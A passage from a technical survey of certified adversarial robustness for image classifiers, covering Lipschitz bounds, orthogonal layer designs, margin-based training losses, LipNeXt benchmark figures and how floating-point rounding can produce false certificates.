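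To bound the Lipschitz constant on a ball of radius ε around an input, one method first computes an interval containing every possible value entering each ReLU. If the upper end of the interval is at most zero, the ReLU outputs zero throughout the ball, so changes in its input don't affect later layers. The method therefore deletes the row that produces the ReLU's input from one weight matrix and the column that multiplies its output from the next. The product of the spectral norms of the reduced matrices is a Lipschitz constant for the network on the ball. It is never larger than the product for the full matrices, because deleting a row or column cannot increase a spectral norm.

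In the network for |x|, the input to the second ReLU lies between −1.5 and −0.5 on the ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1, so that ReLU is inactive throughout the ball. Deleting its row from the first weight matrix and its column from the second leaves two matrices of norm 1, which lowers the Lipschitz bound from 2 to the exact value of 1.

The resulting certificate cannot extend beyond the ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of ε and m/(√2·L), where m is the smallest margin and L is the local constant. A larger ε allows a larger certificate but usually leaves fewer inactive ReLUs.

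An ordinary ReLU is constant only when its input is negative. Huang and colleagues therefore cap each one at a trainable upper limit, so that it is also constant when its input is high enough. They also add a training penalty that encourages units to stay in one of their constant ranges. With these changes, they could remove more than 45% of the rows and columns.

On CIFAR-10, they certified 54.3% of the test images for ℓ2 perturbations of size 36/255, or about 0.14. The share rose to 60.7% when they replaced ReLU with a clipped version of MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs. Both figures exceeded the best earlier Lipschitz-based results. These figures depend on training as well as on the tighter bound, because the training loss uses the local constant to compute the worst-case scores, so minimizing the loss favors weights that keep the constant small.

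### Linear heads on pretrained encoders

A common way to build a classifier is to take an encoder pretrained on a large dataset, keep it fixed and train only a linear softmax head for the new task. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) study how much robustness such a classifier inherits from its encoder.

They first prove that the cross-entropy loss changes by at most twice the ℓ∞ change in the scores, and two is the smallest possible constant for that norm. To prove this, they write the difference between two losses as a score difference minus the logarithm of an average of exponentials, then bound the logarithm with Jensen's inequality. As printed, this step covers only one sign of the difference, but exchanging the two score vectors proves the other.

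Let s_i be the furthest that an allowed perturbation can move the features of input x_i, measured in ℓ2. Nern and colleagues call the average of the s_i the adversarial sensitivity score. For any dataset, their bound is

average worst loss − average loss ≤ 2 · max_k ‖w_k‖₂ · (1/N) Σ_i s_i.

A version of the bound for new data adds a term for sampling error and assumes the loss has an upper limit. The score needs no labels, so one can compute it before choosing a task. The factor in front is twice the length of the longest class weight vector. The largest distance D between two class weight vectors is never larger than this, so replacing the factor with D would tighten the bound with little extra work.

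Their second theorem says that the prediction y at x cannot change if the features move by no more than

min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j)/‖w_y − w_j‖₂.

This is the exact radius of a linear classifier, applied to the features.

The experiments used two adversarially trained encoders. One was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. The other was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with perturbations of 1/255. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene).

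| Encoder | New task | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

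Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, but many others did too. The condition assumes that any movement of the features leads straight to the nearest decision boundary, and most movements do not. An appendix table for the CIFAR-100 encoder gives somewhat different shares for the same condition: 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1%.

The bound on the loss is looser still. With the CIFAR-100 encoder and CIFAR-10 as the new task, the sensitivity score was 0.98 and the longest weight vector had length 4.4, so the bound allows the average loss to rise by up to 8.6, but the attack raised it by 0.74. Over the six combinations, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the measured rise.

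These figures are not certificates, because Nern and colleagues found the feature movements with a gradient attack, which gives only a lower bound on how far the features can move. A certificate would need an upper bound, such as ε times a Lipschitz constant of the encoder, and fewer images would then meet the condition.

A high sensitivity score was still a useful warning that robustness might not carry over to a new task. For the ImageNet encoder, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Robustness largely carried over to Intel Image but not to CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, whose small images had to be enlarged to fit the encoder.

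Penalizing the head's weights made the loss rise less under attack, for example by 0.46 instead of 0.74 for CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder. Nern and colleagues take this as support for such penalties, but smaller weights act like a higher softmax temperature, which makes the loss less steep without moving any decision boundary. The smaller rise therefore does not show that fewer predictions changed.

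Retraining the whole network instead of only the head changes the encoder, so the earlier score no longer applies. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%, although it raised ordinary accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2%. With the ImageNet encoder, which was already sensitive to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack rose from about 16% to 38.4%.

### Feature-convex networks and one-sided certificates

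Convexity can be built into a deeper part of the network than the head. A feature-convex network for two classes computes a score g(φ(x)) and predicts class 1 if the score is positive and class 2 otherwise. The encoder φ has a known Lipschitz constant, and g is a network that is convex in the features. g is convex if it uses ReLUs and has only nonnegative weights after its first layer, because ReLUs and sums with nonnegative weights preserve convexity.

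The score then lies on or above its tangent plane at φ(x). If g′ is the gradient of g there, a perturbation δ leaves a score of at least

g(φ(x)) − ‖g′‖_* · Lip(φ) · ‖δ‖.

An input that the network assigns to class 1 therefore keeps that class within the radius

g(φ(x)) / (‖g′‖_* · Lip(φ)).

The formula uses the gradient at only one point, so g does not need a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, let φ(x) = x and g(x) = x² − 1. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, which certifies a radius of 8/6 ≈ 1.33. The boundary is at x = 1, so the true distance is 2.

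The certificate works only for class 1. At x = 0 the score is −1, and an attacker would have to raise it above zero to change the prediction. The tangent plane limits how far the score can fall but not how far it can rise, so certifying class 2 would require a separate bound on how fast g grows.

This is enough if mistakes in one direction matter much more than mistakes in the other. For example, a spam filter should make spam class 1, because a spammer wants spam to be accepted and gains nothing when a legitimate message is rejected. The design also restricts what the network can learn, because the features it assigns to class 2 form a convex region. It therefore cannot separate the classes if the features of some spam lie between those of legitimate messages.

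The two-class softmax loss is also a convex score of this kind, which gives another way to avoid the ceiling on certificates from the loss. If the classifier predicts class 1, the loss for label 2 exceeds log 2, so subtracting log 2 gives a positive convex score. Suppose the two class weight vectors are a distance 1 apart and the inputs are the features. At margin 2, the formula certifies a radius of 1.63, compared with 0.57 from the loss for label 1 and an exact radius of 2. At margin 10, it certifies 9.31, while the loss for label 1 gives only 0.69. For this classifier, the method works whichever class is predicted, because the loss for each label is convex.

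### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers present a more basic difficulty, because standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer receives a sequence of tokens, which are vectors representing pieces of text or image patches. For each token x_i, it computes a score x_iᵀAx_j with every token x_j and turns these scores into weights with softmax. It then multiplies the tokens by a value matrix W_V and outputs their weighted average. The softmax map has Lipschitz constant 1/2, but the scores are products of inputs, so they change faster as the inputs grow, as both Luo and colleagues and Brau and colleagues explain.

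Three tokens that are single numbers are enough to show this. Let them be 0, a and −a, and let A and W_V equal 1. The first token has a score of zero with every token, so each weight is 1/3 and its output is zero. If this token increases slightly, weight shifts from −a to a, and the output rises at the rate

(2a² + 1)/3.

This rate is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs. The term that grows with a, 2a²/3, is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss is the same kind of variance.

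If the tokens have limited size, the rate of change is limited too. Luo and colleagues report three such bounds. One, by Hu and colleagues (2024), grows as n² when the overall size of the input is fixed, where n is the number of tokens. Another, by Castin and colleagues (2024), grows only as √n. Both also grow with the square of the input size.

The third, by Yudin and colleagues (2025), uses the attention weights at a given input and bounds the rate of change there by

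‖W_V‖₂ (‖P‖₂ + 2‖x‖₂² ‖A‖₂ max_i ‖J_i‖₂).

Here x is the matrix of all tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights and J_i is the softmax Jacobian for token i. In the example with a = 10, the bound is 134, about twice the actual rate of 67. The norm of J_i is at most 1/2 and is close to zero when nearly all of token i's attention weight is on one token, so the bound can be much smaller if attention is concentrated. But a certificate must hold at every point within the radius, so it needs a limit on the weights throughout that region, not just at its centre.

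Images have bounded pixel values, so a single Lipschitz constant can hold for all permitted images even though no global constant exists. But it must allow for the largest possible tokens in every layer, and multiplying such constants over many layers has the same problem as the product bound. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard spread, makes this harder because it amplifies changes without limit as a token's entries become equal.

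Some attention designs replace the dot product. One computes the attention scores from squared distances between tokens, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant that grows with sequence length. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces layer normalisation. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider these designs more useful for stable training than for certification.

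## Training networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Multiplying layer norms gives a loose Lipschitz bound for an ordinary network because one layer rarely maps the vectors it stretches most to the direction that the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices preserve every length, so their product has norm 1, which equals the product of their norms. Most networks designed for certification combine orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers with activations that never increase distances. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, and a single evaluation gives both a prediction and a certified radius. Whether that radius is large enough to be useful depends mainly on the training loss.

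### Keeping each layer 1-Lipschitz

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. It then preserves the length of every vector v, because ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖². A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot do this, but Luo and colleagues show that it still has Lipschitz constant 1 if WWᵀ = I.

The oldest approach adds a penalty to the training loss. In their Parseval networks, Cisse and colleagues penalise (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F², which is zero only for orthogonal matrices. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty, with β and the step size both ½, replaces W with

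W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which is one step of a classical algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. During training, however, the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away, and the matrix ends up only close to orthogonal. A certificate then requires measuring the layer norms after training.

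Reparameterisation enforces the constraint exactly, at least in theory. The optimiser changes a free matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ turns any matrix into a permitted one. One choice starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A, and takes the matrix exponential

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Transposing gives Wᵀ = exp(−A), so WᵀW = exp(−A)exp(A) = I. With two features, A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0) for some number a, and W is the rotation by the angle a. The layer remains a rotation however gradient descent changes a.

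A program must truncate the series. For a = 0.5, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that multiplies every length by 1.0078. A stack of 32 such layers stretches inputs by a factor of 1.28, so a radius computed with a constant of 1 would be 28% too large. SOC, a convolutional layer, uses such a truncated series. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that SOC layers can exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1. They also found that LOT, which computes an inverse matrix square root by Newton's method, can lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic.

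Their own layer, BRO, needs no iteration. It takes a matrix V with more rows than columns and sets

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is a projection, so P² = P, and W = I − 2P satisfies W² = I − 4P + 4P² = I. Since W is symmetric, WᵀW = I. For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) and acts as a reflection. Because each BRO layer is its own inverse, a single layer cannot represent some orthogonal matrices, such as a 30-degree rotation of the plane.

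Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. Making the filter orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform splits a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and Lai and colleagues apply the BRO formula to each of these matrices to make the whole convolution orthogonal. This requires Fourier transforms and complex arithmetic in every layer.

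Some 1-Lipschitz layers are not orthogonal. AOL divides each column of a free matrix by a number large enough to bring the norm down to at most 1. The convex potential layer maps x to

x − (2/‖θ‖₂²) θᵀReLU(θx + b).

The subtracted term is the gradient of a convex function. Its Jacobian, (2/‖θ‖₂²)θᵀDθ, has eigenvalues between 0 and 2, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The eigenvalues of the layer's Jacobian therefore lie between −1 and 1, and the layer has Lipschitz constant 1. The general rule for residual blocks, 1 + Lip(h), would only give a bound of 3. SLL combines this design with the rescaling from AOL. *Orthogonium* (2025) is an open-source library that collects many such layers.

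Optimising directly over orthogonal matrices makes the free matrix θ unnecessary. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, an ordinary step W − ηG would leave the set of orthogonal matrices. The optimiser instead computes S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW) and replaces W with

W exp(−ηS).

Since Sᵀ = −S, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this method in *LipNeXt* because training steps are small, so a short series is accurate. They stop at the squared term when the update has Frobenius norm below 0.05. In the two-feature example, this causes an error in length of at most about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate over many steps, so *LipNeXt* replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

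### What the last layer adds to the certificate

If the encoder is 1-Lipschitz, the features move no further than the input, so the exact radius of the linear head in feature space is also a certified radius for the input. This radius uses a separate constant for each pair of classes, the distance between their weight vectors. Many papers instead divide the smallest margin by √2 times one Lipschitz constant for the whole network, which never gives a larger radius and can give a much smaller one. If the head is the classifier from the three-class example, the radius falls from 0.50 to 0.23.

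*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a separate Lipschitz constant K_j for each score, so the margin between classes i and j can shrink at a rate of at most K_i + K_j. In the example, the constants are 5, 3 and 4, and the radius is 2/(5 + 3) = 0.25. The paper also describes a tighter variant that bounds each score difference directly.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab et al., 2023) penalises the Lipschitz constants of differences between pairs of scores rather than that of the whole score vector. A penalty on the whole vector also discourages changes that raise all scores equally, which do not alter the prediction.

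### Why cross-entropy leaves the certificates small

The smallest standard radius on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141, with pixel values between 0 and 1. With the √2 factor, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.2 to certify this radius. An ordinary network could reach any margin by scaling up its weights, but the Lipschitz constraint prevents this.

Cross-entropy does not include the margin that the certificate needs as a target. With ten classes, a margin of 0.2 over nine equal competitors gives the true class a probability of only 0.12. At this scale, the loss is nearly linear, so widening a comfortable margin reduces it almost as much as correcting an error. Multiplying the scores by a larger number allows higher probabilities, but the gradient then shrinks too early. With two classes and a factor of 32, the true class reaches a probability of 0.99 at a margin of 0.144, where the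 certified radius is only 0.10 but the gradient has already fallen to 2% of its value at the decision boundary.

Lai and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels, to prove a lower bound on a loss that penalises small margins. The bound rises as the complexity falls, so a network with a tight Lipschitz constraint may lack the capacity to give every training example a large margin, and the loss then determines which examples get one.

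One earlier remedy subtracts γ·max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy, where M is the smallest margin and γ is a chosen weight. According to Lai and colleagues, the gradient of this term jumps at M = 0 and can dominate training. The term also keeps lowering the loss at the same rate as M increases, even for examples already far beyond the target radius.

### Losses that aim at a radius

A simple fix is to subtract an offset ξ from the true class's score during training and divide all scores by a temperature t:

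ℓ(x, y) = t · log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp((ξ − m_j)/t)),

where m_j is the margin over class j. Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced the offset, and later work added the temperature. For a network with Lipschitz constant L and a target radius ε, a typical offset is √2·Lε. At t = 1, the loss is then an upper bound on the worst cross-entropy within distance ε. It is the same bound as for the linear classifier with separate margins, except that √2·L replaces each weight distance. As t approaches zero, the loss approaches max(0, ξ − M), which ignores every example that already has the required margin.

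The table shows how much each loss falls per unit increase in the margin of a two-class, 1-Lipschitz network. The offset of 0.2 corresponds to a target radius of 0.141.

| Margin | Certified radius | No offset, t = 1/32 | Offset 0.2, t = 0.1 | Offset 0.2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.550 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.039 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
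| 0.4 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.450 |
| 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.354 |

With a high temperature, training continues to increase margins that are already large. This fits the observation by Brau and colleagues that a high temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, turns certification into an extra class, written ⊥. If j is the predicted class, the score of ⊥ is

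z_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (z_i + L_ij ε),

where L_ij bounds how fast the margin between i and j can change. This is the highest score, relative to the predicted class, that any competitor could reach within distance ε. If ⊥ does not win, the prediction has a certified radius of at least ε. In the three-class example with ε = 0.2, the scores 5, 3 and 2 give ⊥ a score of 3.8, so the classifier certifies the input. At ε = 0.5, ⊥ ties with the predicted class.

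Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including ⊥, which is never the correct answer. In the example the loss rises from 0.170 to 0.396, because ⊥ takes some of the probability. Leino and colleagues obtained better results with a loss that separates accuracy from robustness,

CE(z, y) + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ p),

where CE is the cross-entropy without the extra class, p and p̄ are the probabilities without and with it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The weight λ sets the balance.

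The EMMA loss, which LipNeXt uses, adds an offset to the score of each wrong class before computing the cross-entropy:

log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j + ξ_j(x))).

The offsets ξ_j depend on the current example. Brau and colleagues explain that EMMA requires the large radius against the competing class that is close, rather than equally against all classes. The logit annealing loss of Lai and colleagues is based on a similar idea. It puts less pressure on margins that are already well above the target, so that the network can use its limited capacity for the other examples.

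Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, treat the temperature as a way to set the Lipschitz constant. Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by t gives a network with constant 1/t, so they drop t from the loss and adjust the constant L itself. Their guide is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. After each training epoch, they find the factor T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data when the scores are divided by it, and then update

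L ← L/T.

An overconfident network has T above 1, which tightens the constraint, and an underconfident one has T below 1, which relaxes it. Runs from four starting values converged to the same constant. Training then continues with L fixed and the held-out data included.

Dividing the scores by T after training would not change any certified radius, but training under a different constant changes what the network learns. In one experiment, the best-calibrated network had L near 32, while a network trained with L = 1 needed its scores multiplied by only 1.85. Chiron and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the 1-Lipschitz network's lower accuracy, which warrants less confidence. Calibration selects one compromise between accuracy and robustness, regardless of the radius a user needs. Changing the offset ξ gives other compromises that are also calibrated.

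### LipNeXt and the certified accuracy figures

LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. Each block adds a learned value for every image position, multiplies the channels (the features at each position) by an orthogonal matrix R, and shifts some of them one position up, down, left or right. It then multiplies by Rᵀ and by another orthogonal matrix, adds a bias, and applies an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. A shift with wrap-around edges only reorders values, so it preserves all distances between inputs.

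Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem fails when the filter is as large as the image. On an image three pixels wide, for example, a filter with the entries 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 in one row also preserves distances. The theorem holds for filters less than half as wide and high as the image, because two nonzero entries at opposite ends of the filter would create an overlap that nothing else could cancel. The error does not affect the certificates, which only require that shifts preserve distances.

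Accuracy depends heavily on the shifts. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 53.6% with no channels shifted, 73.2% with a quarter shifted and 67.4% with all shifted. The next table compares LipNeXt with earlier networks trained without extra data. LiResNet is a residual network that estimates its layer norms during training and penalises large ones, and BRONet uses BRO layers and logit annealing.

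| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
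| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Hu and colleagues say that AOL is the only network that beats LipNeXt on any of these measures, but SLL also beats it at a radius of 108/255. The larger LipNeXt does better than the smaller one at 36/255 and slightly worse at the two larger radii.

For ImageNet, they trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, each with a training radius 1.5 times as large.

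| Network | Parameters | Generated training data | Accuracy, 36/255 network (%) | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy, radius-1 network (%) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
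| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, the gain over LiResNet is 8.2 percentage points. The larger LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, but at radius 36/255 it certifies only 0.5 points more than BRONet with generated data and 3.6 points more than BRONet without it. Even a radius of 1 is small for such images, because spreading it evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image changes each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

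Radius 1 is a standard choice for randomised smoothing, which obtains a known Lipschitz constant without restricting the layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities that a noisy copy gets the most and second most common class, the certified radius is

(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Brau and colleagues derive this formula from the fact that Ψ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier. Like the log-odds of a linear classifier, Ψ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, so high confidence can give a large radius. But the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, which takes thousands of evaluations per image and leaves a small chance that the certificate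 is wrong.

### Loose bounds, limited expressiveness or too little data

Researchers disagree about why certified accuracy remains well below ordinary accuracy. Many predictions may be robust, but the Lipschitz bound is too loose to prove it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives evidence for this from a small fully connected CIFAR-10 network. The bound certified 46.1% of the network's predictions at radius 0.141, and attacks changed at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided, although stronger attacks might change some of these too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports a gap of only 1.7 percentage points for a similar MNIST network at radius 0.3, so looseness explains little there.

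In principle, a single global constant can certify as many points as local constants can. Leino and colleagues prove that if one classifier's local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points, some other function certifies the same points, with the same predictions, through its global constant. Certified points from different classes must be more than 2ε apart, so one can place the decision boundary halfway between them and use the distance to that boundary, which has slope 1 everywhere, as the score. The theorem does not show that training can find such a function, or that multiplying layer norms would give its true constant.

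Limited expressiveness is another explanation, and it can depend on the activation, as with the function |x|. A ReLU network can map x to (x, −x)/√2, apply ReLU, and then use output weights (1, 1)/√2. Both weight matrices have norm 1, but the result is |x|/2 because one ReLU is always inactive. MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs, turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights (1, −1)/√2 then recover |x| exactly.

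Brau and colleagues report that networks with sorting activations can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function when the layers satisfy an ℓ∞ constraint. This result does not immediately extend to the ℓ2 constraint used for certification. Residual networks with ReLU that are 1-Lipschitz can also approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function, but it is not known whether this holds for several outputs. These theorems place no limit on network size, so they do not establish how much a network of practical size can represent.

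Experiments suggest that a network's size and design affect its certified accuracy. Tobler and colleagues reached 35.95% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected ReLU network, compared with 78.1% for the best networks at the same radius, and suspect that their design lacks capacity. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. A tight bound does not always reduce accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary network with a bound of 7,618.8, and it stayed more accurate under stronger attacks. But 45% is low for CIFAR-10, and the constraint may reduce accuracy more in networks that perform better.

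On CIFAR-10, the amount of training data seems to matter most for certified accuracy. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%, and that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%. The choice of layer mattered much less: seven earlier constructions of similar size, all trained with generated data, scored between 76.4% and 78.3%. Hu and colleagues found that enlarging LipNeXt further without generated data improved accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. When generated data was added, a 512-million-parameter network reached 92.7% accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

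Adversarial training needs similarly large amounts of data, although it does not have to certify robustness. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images and still reached only 74% accuracy under attack. That figure is for ℓ∞ attacks, so it is not directly comparable with the certified accuracies, but it shows that loose bounds cannot be the only obstacle to robustness. On ImageNet, LipNeXt kept improving with size even without generated data, so limited capacity probably matters more there.

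### Computing the constant safely

An underestimate of the Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius too large. Power iteration, the usual method for computing spectral norms, produces this error. It starts from a vector v, repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW, and estimates the norm as ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. This ratio approaches the spectral norm from below, but it may converge to a smaller value if the starting vector is orthogonal to the direction W stretches most.

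Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with M₀ = W, computes M_{i+1} = M_iᵀM_i and reports

‖M_n‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

Each step squares the spectral norm, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so every value is an upper bound. Squaring also makes the largest singular value dominate the others, so the ratio of the two norms approaches 1. The table shows both methods for the weight matrix of the three-class example, whose spectral norm is 6.236. Power iteration starts from (1, 0).

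| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.243 | 7.071 |
| 1 | 5.778 | 6.360 |
| 2 | 6.192 | 6.242 |

Programming errors can do more harm than stopping an iteration early. Tobler and colleagues found two bugs and a rounding problem in the published GloRo implementation, each of which could produce false certificates. In one demonstration, the implementation gave an MNIST network a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Leino and colleagues reported 63% at this radius for a network trained with GloRo.

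They wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its machine-checked proof covers the program code as well as the mathematics. The certifier uses Gram iteration, a separate constant for each pair of classes, and exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.22 percentage points below that of the unverified GloRo implementation, and on MNIST the two agreed to within 0.01. Computing the CIFAR-10 norms in exact fractions took tens of hours, but Murray reduced this to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and adding a proven bound on its rounding error.

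The proof still assumes that the classifier itself computes with exact real numbers, but in practice networks round after every operation. A network that rounds is no longer Lipschitz, since two arbitrarily close inputs can round to outputs a fixed distance apart. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and a search among the test images at the standard radii found none. But someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger without noticeably reducing accuracy. In networks altered this way, the search found 24 false certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, all at the standard radii.

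Murray's remedy is to require

z_y − z_j > L_yj ε + E_j,

where E_j bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the input and everywhere within distance ε. The table gives the certified robust accuracy for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column uses a 64-bit run of the same network to tighten E_j.

| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy (%) | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With 64-bit run |
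|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Accounting for rounding reduces certified accuracy most on CIFAR-10, because its inputs are large compared with the certified radius and the rounding bound grows with the size of the inputs. In 64-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding did not reduce certified accuracy on any of the networks Murray tested, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no inputs.

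The LipNeXt certificates do not include such a term. Hu and colleagues trained the networks in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. If every operation rounded to this format, Murray's worst-case bounds would be useless for any layer with 256 or more inputs, and even the smallest LipNeXt in the tables has 1,024 channels. The certificates are therefore proofs about a network that computes in exact arithmetic, although none of this shows that any of them is false.
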